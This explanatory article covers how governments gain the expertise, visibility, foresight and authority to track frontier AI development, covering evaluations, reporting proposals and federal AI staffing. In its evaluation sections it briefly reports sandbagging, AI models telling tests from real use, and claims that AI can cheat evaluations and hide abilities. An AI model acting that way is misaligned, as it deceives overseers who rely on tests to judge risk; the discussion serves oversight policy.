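# Government capacity to understand AI and track private-sector progress

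## What governments need to know about AI and why it is hard to learn

A government's technical capacity in artificial intelligence (AI) is its ability to obtain, interpret and use technical information about AI systems through its own staff, tools and institutions. A few private companies build the most capable systems, so officials have to learn from outside those companies what the systems can do, how fast they are improving and which dangers to prepare for.

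Governments now face questions like whether someone could use a model due for release in 30 days to break into a power company's network. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for models with strong hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that developers can give the government 30 days with a new model before "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, receive it.

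To answer the minister, the official needs to know at least:

- what the model can do when a skilled person gives it hacking tools and lets it run for days, which may be far more than it does in a chat window;
- how much that adds to what criminals and foreign agencies already manage without it;
- how well the company's safeguards hold up against someone who rephrases a forbidden request or splits it into harmless-looking steps;
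- who will get the model and in what form, since a company can cut off a customer who uses it online but cannot recall files that anyone may download;
- what the power company itself runs: how old its software is, whether the office network connects to the control equipment, and who would notice an intruder.

The developer knows the model and its safeguards, the power company knows its network, and intelligence agencies know something about the attackers. None of them can answer the minister alone, so the official has to combine what they know within thirty days.

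### What a frontier model is and how companies build one

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats frontier models as the most capable "foundation models", which are general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many different applications. Its examples from March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Newer models have since overtaken all of its examples, so an agency that monitors the frontier has to keep updating which models it counts as frontier models.

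Nearly all these models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Engineers feed the model examples rather than writing rules for it, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model's output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes the stages of development. In pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer, or solutions in mathematics and code that a computer can check. Finally, the developer adds other software around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests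 and "scaffolding" that lets it plan and use tools.

Developers do not write an AI model's abilities into it, so no one can determine what it can do from its design. Developers, like governments, have to test the model to find out.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the commonest kind of model, a rule of thumb gives

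$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of word-pieces in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion word-pieces would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. This is a total and not a speed: many chips could reach it in a month, or fewer chips in a year. Lawmakers have used compute as a threshold for extra duties, and it has one great convenience, which is that a company can work it out before training starts, when there is nothing yet to test. It gives no direct information about hacking.

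To find that out, an official needs a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do. In the power company case, testers might build a copy of a typical utility's network, give the model the tools intruders usually use, and count how often it reaches the control equipment. What officials can conclude depends heavily on the details of the test. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent, a model set up to pursue a goal with tools, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But finding vulnerabilities is only one part of an intrusion, and the result doesn't show whether the same agent could combine several of them inside a live network without setting off an alarm.

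Success in these tests is also stronger evidence than failure. A model that gets in has the ability, but one that fails may lack it, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. The model may also have underperformed because it was being tested, a pattern called sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments.

Companies can use a finished model in their own work, which is called internal deployment, before they offer it to customers or publish its weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators can follow a released model through user complaints, outside research and press coverage, none of which exist for a model used only internally. The official's thirty days may therefore begin rather late in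 the model's life.

### Expertise, visibility, foresight and authority

When people complain that a government "doesn't understand AI", they may mean that it lacks any of four things: expertise (people who can interpret evidence), visibility (evidence for those people to interpret), foresight (a view of what comes next), or authority (the power to act on what it knows). Having three of these does not make up for lacking the fourth, as some hypothetical governments can show. All of them face the power company question.

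A government can have a law that requires a developer to hand over its test results, a forecasting unit that expected the model, and the power to delay its release, and still fail to assess the model properly because its staff lack expertise. The developer might deliver four hundred pages of results on time, but if nobody on the staff notices that the testers gave the model only one attempt at each attack and no tools, the ministry may accept the summary's low risk rating and allow the release. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues more generally that an agency that cannot understand how companies operate cannot effectively oversee them.

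Another government might have excellent security researchers, who predicted that hacking models of this strength would appear within the year, and a law that lets it stop a release. But if the company has no duty to tell the government anything, it could train the model, use it internally for five months and then launch it, and the researchers would learn about it from the news. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that a catastrophically dangerous model could reach the public before officials knew it existed.

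Lack of foresight is harder to spot because everything seems to work. A third regulator has the experts, sees every model early and can block any of them. It tests each model carefully and finds it safe enough, but never considers what later models will be able to do. Then a model arrives that can get into the network. The regulator catches it and delays it, but a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model four months later, and replacing the power company's old control software will take three years. To replace the software in time, the government needed to anticipate this capability years earlier.

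In the last case, the government knew the model was coming and had full access to it, and its testers broke into the copied network in an afternoon. The government asked the company to delay the release, but the company refused because a rival was about to launch, and the government took no further action. The Congressional Research Service sees a milder version of this risk in the American scheme of June 2026, which may leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part or the review period is too short. American officials do have some power to act. The agency's briefing also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

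Governments rarely lack only one of the four abilities, and the abilities strengthen each other. Legal power can produce visibility, for example, and experts know which documents to demand. But the remedies differ. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) separates secrecy, which disclosure can in principle cure, from the gap between what a system can do and what its overseers can understand, which disclosure alone does not close. The paper also argues that the usual remedies for secrecy lose most of their effectiveness once an AI system can cheat in its evaluations and hide its abilities. This argument has some merit, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. But it seems a better argument for skilled testers than against disclosure, because a regulator with no access to the model could not discover the cheating.

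### Scale and capability trajectory

The scale of private AI work is the money, chips and staff that go into it. A government can know this and still not know the work's capability trajectory, which is what the systems can do and how fast that changes.

Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that at that rate the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. They also cite an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. The two rates are so close that people may be tempted to infer one from the other.

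Governments would be mistaken to judge AI capabilities by training compute or spending alone. Much of the recent improvement has come after pre-training, from refining models and letting them compute for longer before they answer. A threshold based on training compute can miss these gains. Developers can also train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, so a small laboratory's system can improve sharply with little extra spending. Spending can also rise without any gain in ability, for instance when a company buys chips to serve more customers.

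For the official with the power company question, a count of the developer's chips is weak evidence, because it shows only that the developer could train a large model. A test of the new model is much better evidence, but measuring how fast AI is improving takes repeated tests of comparable difficulty. Bengio and colleagues estimated that coding agents in late 2025 could complete tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents have since gone far beyond that, so an official still planning around the half-hour figure would underestimate what they can do.

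### Why companies know more than governments

Economists use the term information asymmetry when one party has much more relevant information than the other. AI developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in their own tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. There are legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. But secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on material the company had no licence to use.

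In many sciences, an outsider who doubts a result can repeat the experiment. Repeating an AI company's experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so officials and independent researchers depend on what the company tells them. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, AI regulation differs from regulation in other high-risk fields because information about internal systems leaves an AI company only when the company chooses to release it.

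AI companies know more about their models than governments do, but even they cannot reliably explain why a model produces a particular output or always predict what a new model will do. A government that obtained everything a company knew could still not fully answer a minister's questions.

Governments started out better informed than private companies about some earlier technologies. The US government made the first atomic bombs in laboratories and factories that it owned, and after the war it kept legal control of the nuclear material. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. Officials with questions about either technology could ask a colleague, or a contractor who was obliged to answer. Governments also paid for much of the early university research on AI, but private companies now fund most of the work at the frontier, control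 the models and employ the people who understand them.

### From the 2016 White House report to today's agencies

The Obama administration recognized part of this problem in 2016. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held a series of workshops on AI that year, and in October it published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report recommended that a government subcommittee track milestones in AI and report on them to senior officials. It also asked companies to "keep government updated" on their progress in AI and on how likely they were to reach a milestone soon. It set no deadline or format for these updates, and no penalty for companies that didn't provide them. Commercial laboratories regularly published their research at the time, so a voluntary request may have seemed enough, although the report warned that competition could make laboratories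 more secretive and progress harder to monitor.

They also thought that AI with the full range of human mental abilities was at least decades away, and that long-term worries about it should have little impact on current policy. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a commentary from a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, reproduces these judgements.

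Progress toward the milestones that researchers suggested has been uneven. One was a single method that could handle work for which AI had previously needed several. This has largely been achieved with the transformer, the network design behind most leading models, which has improved translation, image recognition and speech recognition. Another was a robot that could do the full range of routine housework as well as a person, but robots still could not do basic housework at the end of 2025. An official who had tracked only the housework milestone over those nine years would have missed most of the progress in AI.

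Five years after the White House report, Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, found that governments still learned about AI mainly through occasional meetings of experts. They proposed that governments continuously measure AI themselves. Governments began setting up specialist agencies in 2023, the year Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

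In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025), the standards institute that houses it, described as industry's main government contact for testing. It took its present name after President Trump announced in September 2026 that the United States would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026).

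Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, which entered into force in 2024.

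## The argument that governments should monitor AI themselves

Two years before governments began setting up agencies to test AI models, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that governments needed something similar. Whittlestone then worked at a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to human survival, and Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that governments would have to monitor. Later writers have used much the same argument to support very different policies, from deregulating AI to halting its development.

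### What Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021

AI technologies kept surprising governments, although researchers had developed them openly for more than a decade. Companies such as Clearview AI were selling facial recognition, and people were making convincing fake videos, before officials had thought much about either. Governments track inflation to manage the economy, and they count traffic before building roads, but they had no regular figures on AI.

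Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating that measurement over time. Testing a facial recognition system once shows how often it confuses two people, and repeating the test shows whether it is improving. A government that monitors several fields can also compare their progress. If it found that tools for attacking software were improving faster than tools for defending it, for example, it could put more money into the defensive tools.

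Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure both AI systems already in use and the research that might lead to new ones. For systems in use, their model was the work on facial recognition. In 2018, a project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems from five companies and found that accuracy varied with people's gender and skin type. IBM updated its system in response. The project had built on an earlier dataset and methods from NIST, which tested more than a hundred systems in 2019 and also found significant differences between demographic groups. These audits were occasional, but developers keep changing their systems after release, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously.

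To track new research, officials could count the papers on each topic, follow scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) and estimate from published papers how much computing power a result required. They could also monitor abilities that matter for security, such as recognising a speaker's voice or attacking software without human help.

Government would choose the questions and keep the core datasets and search tools, while universities and companies could do much of the work. Whittlestone and Clark gave three reasons for giving government this role. Officials who commission a measurement are more likely to use it, the work trains public servants who can then advise other departments, and the government can reuse its tools without depending on a supplier. Some American projects are now somewhat similar. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes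 a government programme that grades models in selected areas using data that only it holds. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) covers a more mixed arrangement, in which the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with eight small projects:

- check whom existing AI datasets represent, and pay for new ones to fill the gaps;
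- use publication records to compare the country's research with that of others;
- hold competitions that show how far a technology has come, for instance in finding flaws in vision systems;
- fund better ways of assessing commercially important technologies;
- track which economically important tasks AI systems have started to do;
- keep a national record of harm that AI systems cause;
- follow AI adoption and spending in each sector;
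- work out who controls the skilled people, computing power and data that AI progress depends on.

Officials can learn from a competition even when its results are disappointing. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held an annual contest for robots that pick items from shelves. Whittlestone and Clark understood that Amazon ended it because progress had been slower than the company hoped. Knowing about this slow progress would have been useful to an official who worried about warehouse jobs in 2017.

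Whittlestone and Clark say in a footnote that governments would test only what is commercially available and would not seek more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer gets. This made the plan easy for companies to accept, but it left a large gap, because officials would learn nothing directly about a model before its release. The gap mattered less in 2021, when the leading laboratories still published much of their work and the main problem was that nobody in government was reading it systematically.

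### Two British proposals from 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training data. The company gave competition and safety as its reasons. *Keeping an eye on AI*, a 2023 study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, used the omissions as an example of what happens when private companies decide how much to share about the most advanced systems.

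The institute surveyed the organisations that were already tracking AI and found that each had limitations. The research group Epoch had compiled data on over 500 models, but it relied on what developers published, so it missed unreleased models. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm, relied on news and user reports and probably over-represented spectacular failures compared with common, minor ones. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had tended to expect AI developments sooner than they happened. Stanford's AI Index was broad but came out only once a year.

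The government could fill some of these gaps because it can compel disclosure. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that ministers could require developers to report training compute and data in a standard form, and could make cloud companies ask customers who train models for the same documents. It proposed three pilots: a public record of AI harms, including cases known only to regulators; regular figures on computing power use; and advance notice of large training runs.

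Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, worked out the last of these ideas in June 2023 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Three leading laboratories had just promised the British government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone thought this was not enough, because access comes only once there is a model to try. They proposed that companies also send a "training run report", ideally a month before training began, and then fuller versions during training and before and after release. It would state:

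- what the company intended the model to do;
- every evaluation the company had run, with the results, including tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking and weapon design;
- how much compute the training took, on which chips and where.

A policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports and advise the rest of the government. Officials could learn things from the reports that they could not learn by using the model, and see the results of tests they did not yet know how to run.

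Both proposals went beyond the 2021 paper by asking for information that customers cannot get. If a company refused, the Ada Lovelace Institute would have the government impose a legal duty to report on developers of systems above some threshold of risk, while the GovAI pilot was entirely voluntary. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that a report might leak to a competitor, and that companies might avoid running a test if they had to hand over an alarming result. They suggested assurances about how officials would use the information, and perhaps some protection from liability. The second worry is serious, because a badly designed reporting scheme could leave both the company and the government knowing less than before. A legal duty to report results would not solve this problem unless the law also required the tests.

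### The argument in five premises

These proposals share an argument that one can set out as follows:

1. Good AI policy requires timely knowledge of what AI systems can do and how people use them.
2. Companies will not supply enough of this knowledge unprompted.
3. Outside researchers cannot fill the gap.
4. Governments can gain the ability to do so at a reasonable cost.
5. Better knowledge leads to better decisions.

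Therefore, governments should monitor AI themselves.

People who want to leave AI to the market can even reject the claim that governments need to understand AI to make policy. Courts and regulators already deal with harmful products under existing law, and they can usually wait for the harm to appear. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, share much of this camp's distrust of early regulation, but they point out that hardly anyone would take the same approach to private ownership of nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to the military, governments will have to act, and it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure testing.

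*Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (Howell, 2024) borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can quantify, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Even developers cannot always predict what their systems will do, so some of the knowledge that policymakers need may not exist anywhere. This limits what monitoring can achieve, but it is not a good reason to skip tests that would reduce the uncertainty. Howell concludes that monitors must understand the industries that use AI as well as the technology, which would take more capacity than the British proposals called for.

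Companies publish a great deal about their AI systems, including technical papers, safety policies, and "model cards" that describe a model's intended uses and limitations. In 2021 this was a strong objection to the claim that they keep too much to themselves, and Whittlestone and Clark partly accepted it, since most of their plan consisted of analysing public material. The objection is weaker now because OpenAI's decision to withhold technical details of GPT-4 shows that a company can stop publishing whenever its interests change. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist. Companies also choose their own tests and formats, so an official who reads two safety reports may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

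Independent evaluators are probably the best alternative to government monitoring. They can hire without civil service procedures and pay caps, and they often work faster than an agency could, but they need the companies' cooperation. In a survey cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, almost all the algorithm auditors said that companies' reluctance to take part was one of their largest barriers, and many could not publish their findings because of confidentiality agreements. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would pay for monitoring schemes that served commercial interests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by evaluators they select. Governments now do some testing too, so "entirely" is too strong,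 but the claim fits the prediction fairly well. Outside evaluators also lack the classified intelligence needed to judge whether a hacking model helps a particular foreign agency.

A government that monitors AI itself can leave some tests to outside evaluators, but someone in government has to choose the questions, obtain access for the evaluators and be able to recognise a poor answer.

The direct costs look modest. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted a team of three. The Biden administration once proposed requiring developers to report regularly on their most advanced models. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Testing costs more, because it needs expensive computing power and people whom AI companies also want to hire. Regulators tend to be optimistic about such budgets. In a study of "sandboxes", in which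 companies try out new products under supervision, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources required.

A monitoring agency that relies on companies for models, documents and experienced staff also has reasons not to offend them, and politicians can press it to reach convenient findings. Whittlestone and Clark respond to the concern about industry by arguing that if governments stay out, companies will write the standards and then judge their own compliance. This is a fair point about industry, but it does not address pressure from politicians. A better safeguard against both is to have several monitors, inside and outside government, who can check each other's results.

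Many companies worry more about licensing. A government that tests every important model before release already has much of what it needs to require permission for release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 tries to rule this out. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points to a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), supporters of market-led development welcomed the voluntary terms and the shortening of the review period from 90 days to 30.

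Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, nevertheless warns that the scheme could become a set of requirements in practice. The public cannot easily check whether it has, because the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Critics could also point to Clark, who in 2021 asked only for measurement. In June 2026, ThePrint's *Why Anthropic and Open AI want a global AI watchdog* (2026) quoted him as wanting the option to put a foot on the brake, while Anthropic was calling for a way to slow or pause frontier development worldwide.

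So the worry has some basis. Winter and Bullock reply that governments will regulate a transformative technology sooner or later, and that ignorant officials will do it more harshly and less competently. Their argument should persuade people who expect AI to become that important. Someone who expects it to remain an ordinary industry could reasonably reply that weak agencies protect against bad rules. But test results can also weaken the case for requiring a licence, by showing that a model people feared is harmless.

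The claim that better knowledge leads to better decisions is the weakest of the five. Winter and Bullock recall that for over a decade the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing at about 25% a year. The agency had plenty of statistics. Whittlestone and Clark foresaw a related failure, in which a government sets up a measurement body with no connection to decision-makers. They proposed starting each project with a specific policy problem and a named group of officials who wanted the answer. That makes it more likely that someone will read the results, but it does not ensure that they will believe a trend that seems absurd.

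Measurement can still do some good when officials ignore it. IBM changed its facial recognition system after Gender Shades, though no regulator ordered it to. Whittlestone and Clark hoped that governments would publish rankings of AI systems so that buyers could compare them and companies would compete to do well. Publishing results works best for faults that customers care about, such as a system's failure to recognise their faces. It would probably work less well for a model's ability to help hackers, which some customers might want.

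### Restraint and competitiveness in the 2026 proposals

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more urgent version of the case. Barnett argues that governments may later want to restrain AI and may by then have lost the ability to do so. His argument does not assume that they should restrain it now.

The argument depends on a difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that they are hard to hide, but running the finished model may take only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which a laptop's drive can hold, and training normally produces many copies of a model's weights. Nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. A government that wants to prevent the use of a catastrophically dangerous model therefore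 has to act before the company finishes training it. By that standard, the American scheme of June 2026 applies too late, because it covers only finished models.

Governments will not be able to monitor AI for long just by counting chips, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Estimates of this reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At those rates, a developer could match one of today's models in three years with between 27 and 216,000 times less compute. A compute limit that seems strict today could therefore soon allow dangerous models through, and the estimates vary too widely to predict when.

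Barnett wants the law to require companies to report their models' abilities, safety incidents and stocks of chips, and to protect employees who raise concerns. Barnett also wants governments to pay particular attention to AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop better ones, and suggests resident inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants. Barnett acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that researchers don't know how to turn a score into a level of risk, so an inspector on site could still fail to recognise the point of no return. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, but a reader who doubts the danger could see the same gaps in knowledge as a reason to wait for better tests.

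*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published in March 2026 by the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, starts from a different worry, that the United States might lose the AI race. Its main example is electricity. By 2020, researchers had described how language models improve with more computing power, and the brief argues that anyone who extended those trends could have predicted AI's demand for energy by 2022. A small government office that followed the trends could have warned the White House, which could then have removed obstacles to building power plants before the shortage arrived. The institute calls this "proactive deregulation".

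It is easier to pick the right trend in hindsight. Many trends in 2020 did not continue, and the brief does not explain how its office would have identified the ones that would. But the office would have cost little compared with a power shortage, so it would have been worth funding even if it raised many false alarms.

The institute wants CAISSI, then called CAISI, to become this office, among other things. Companies could volunteer confidential reports to it on where AI was heading. It would also help intelligence agencies decide what to look for abroad and send senior officials a quarterly report on international competition. The America First Policy Institute calculated that CAISSI had received $30 million since its founding, against more than $330 million for its British counterpart, and asked Congress to give it $50–100 million a year. The largest single training runs may soon cost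 $1 billion, ten times the upper figure.

Barnett and the America First Policy Institute agree on almost nothing about regulation, but both want the government to have a permanent ability to track what AI companies are building. Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparing for later ones. They note that hardly anyone publicly opposes more investment in testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, civil society groups and the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, all support more investment.

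Supporters of government monitoring would disagree about how to respond to what it found. If CAISI learned that a company's internal model could do most of the work of developing its successor, the America First Policy Institute would probably want to help the company get electricity and protect the model from Chinese spies. Barnett would want the government to be able to stop the next training run. Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators could write rules in advance that would take effect only if something like this happened.

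Companies can anticipate these reactions and will decide what to share based on them. A company might tell an agency about its new model if it expected help with a power plant, but not if it expected an order to stop training. Voluntary reports may therefore be enough for the America First Policy Institute's purposes, but a government that wants to keep Barnett's option open will need the power to require them.

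## Technical staff in government

A government that receives reports from AI companies still needs people who can understand them. Officials need technical knowledge of AI for four kinds of work, and each suits a somewhat different person:

- Testers run experiments on models. They have to write the software that lets a model use tools, draw out its best performance, and know the field in question, such as hacking or biology.
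- Reviewers judge the evidence that a company supplies. They have to know how tests go wrong and notice what a report leaves out.
- Buyers and operators choose AI products for the government's own use and keep them running, which takes knowledge of contracts, data protection and very old databases.
- Advisers tell a minister or legislator what the evidence means for a decision, often by the end of the day.

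Being good at one of these jobs doesn't make someone good at the others. For example, an official might have thirty days to find out whether a new model could break into a power company's network. An engineer who has spent five years installing AI tools at a tax agency can get software through a security review, but has probably never tried to make a model attack anything. A tester could set up the attack, but might then write a memo that no minister could use. A procurement specialist would read the developer's test results for signs that the product works, but the official needs to know whether the developer tried hard enough to make it misbehave.

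Many of these jobs also require expertise in a second field. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the US government could call up outside experts in an emergency, found that the government's AI teams were often small and lacked people with both kinds of expertise. For example, the cyber agencies have many skilled hackers, but few who also know AI.

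The House's draft defence bill for 2027 would require officials in critical purchasing roles to prove that they understand AI, and a course certificate would not be enough. *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that this would strengthen the workforce that buys and oversees AI, but not the technical staff who build it.

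### What Brookings found in the job listings

Nobody has a full count of the AI experts in the US government. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, addresses the question indirectly, using the inventories of AI uses that agencies published from 2023 to 2025, official memoranda, public comments, job listings, and 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies.

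One study examined over 165,000 federal job listings, posted between January 2016 and March 2026, in seven occupations where AI skills are most likely, such as data science and computer engineering. A language model drafted a list of technical keywords, which the author corrected and used to filter out non-technical jobs and pure IT work. Of the more than 56,000 technical listings that remained, slightly over 1,600, or just under 3%, explicitly asked for AI skills.

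The 3% is an average over ten years, during which the share rose and then fell. In 2016, agencies sought AI skills in none of their listings. In 2024, they did so in 318, about 8% of that year's technical listings, after President Biden ordered a hiring drive for AI talent in October 2023. Since the start of 2025, agencies have posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

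Job listings are decent evidence of what agencies thought they needed and how that changed, but much weaker evidence of what agencies have. A listing doesn't show whether anyone took the job, how good they were at it or whether they are still there. One listing can cover several vacancies, and intelligence agencies recruit largely through their own channels. A statistician who has trained neural networks for years may hold a job whose listing never mentioned AI. Brookings found that even some recent listings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption mention neither AI nor technology.

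The figures also give almost no information about testers and reviewers, because a job listing that mentions "AI skills" could be for any of the four jobs. The Commerce Department's testing body could double its small technical team without visibly changing the 3%.

The inventories give some idea of the workload. Agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, although clearer reporting rules probably explain part of the increase. Agencies must document the safeguards for "high-impact" uses, such as those that decide who gets a benefit. Some of the required information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use in 2025. This suggests that agencies were short of expert reviewers but doesn't prove it, since some offices may have run the checks and left the form incomplete.

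### The 2025 staff cuts

In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernise federal technology and cut waste. Elon Musk led it for its first four months. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the workforce at 22 major agencies shrank by nearly 256,000 people, or more than 11%, between December 2024 and January 2026.

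Technical staff left government along with other employees. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports that 19,519 employees in computing, data and telecommunications jobs left between 20 January and the end of 2025. Agencies hired few replacements, so the net loss was 17,228. Only about 450 of those who left were laid off. The rest retired, resigned or accepted an offer to resign later, though many say they left because of threatened layoffs or a toxic workplace. Offers to resign later appeal most to people who can easily find other work, such as AI specialists.

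Most of the 19,519 were not AI experts, and nobody has published a figure for those who were. The organisers of the Biden hiring drive projected 750 hires by September 2025. These newest AI staff were especially easy to dismiss because federal employees can be on probation, with weaker job protections, for up to three years. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that many recent AI hires were still on probation when the cuts began. The Trump administration also closed 18F, a small team that built digital services for other agencies, and turned the US Digital Service, the White House's technology team, into the home of DOGE.

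Agencies that need AI expertise for security also lost staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government. In June 2026 the president nevertheless gave CISA a role in developing the classified test of models' hacking abilities. AIP reported that the science agencies lost more jobs in a year than in the previous two decades.

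The administration argues that the government was short of technical skills long before 2025. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told Nextgov/FCW that the gaps had persisted for years, and he presents the new recruitment schemes as a modern way to fill them. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, conceded "quite a bit of disruption" but said that there had been no major system disruptions overall.

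Brookings' listing figures support Kupor's account of the history, and Brookings agrees that DOGE identified real problems in federal recruitment. But a shortage of skills is a poor reason to close the teams that previous administrations had set up to relieve it. Barbaccia's test is also the wrong one for testers and reviewers. If a tax agency loses its engineers, its computers may eventually fail and people will notice, but a ministry that loses the only person who could have found the flaw in a company's safety report will accept the report without any visible failure.

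### Why recruitment is hard

Most US federal employees are on a pay scale called the General Schedule. Its upper grades for technologists range from around $100,000 to just under $190,000, while the best-paid researchers at leading AI companies earn millions. The gap is smaller for people from universities and non-profit organisations. It is also smaller in Britain, where UK AISI advertised technical salaries of up to £145,000 in 2025, well above normal civil service rates.

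Promotion may be a bigger problem than pay. Brookings' interviewees complained about it more, because federal technologists often have to change agencies or leave government to advance. Higher pay would help recruit them but wouldn't give them a reason to stay for ten years.

Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A Secret security clearance typically takes several months more, and clearance for the most sensitive intelligence can take over a year. The official with the power company question has thirty days, so anyone the ministry starts to recruit when the model arrives will probably begin work after the model is released.

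Clearance requirements also exclude some candidates. Only US citizens can obtain clearances, and most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Past drug use can disqualify others. Hiring managers who cannot judge technical work rely instead on degrees and long résumés, which some good independent researchers lack.

Conflict-of-interest rules mainly affect people from the companies that governments most need to understand. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or share options, and an official who held them could profit from decisions about the company or its rivals. Selling the shares may be acceptable to someone starting a new career, but few people would do it for a three-month appointment. The US government can appoint temporary experts as "special government employees", who face looser restrictions. This makes hiring easier but increases the risk of conflicts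 of interest.

### Special pay, short tours and reserves

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI talent faster. ARI wants Congress to exempt national security AI jobs from the normal pay caps, as it has for some military cybersecurity staff.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers it prohibitively expensive to keep hundreds of specialists at salaries that compete with industry. That seems to overstate the problem. A hundred specialists at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is small compared with national security budgets. Legal pay ceilings and the politics of paying a civil servant more than the president are probably bigger obstacles than the cost. A government that wants testers and reviewers could also start with far fewer than a hundred.

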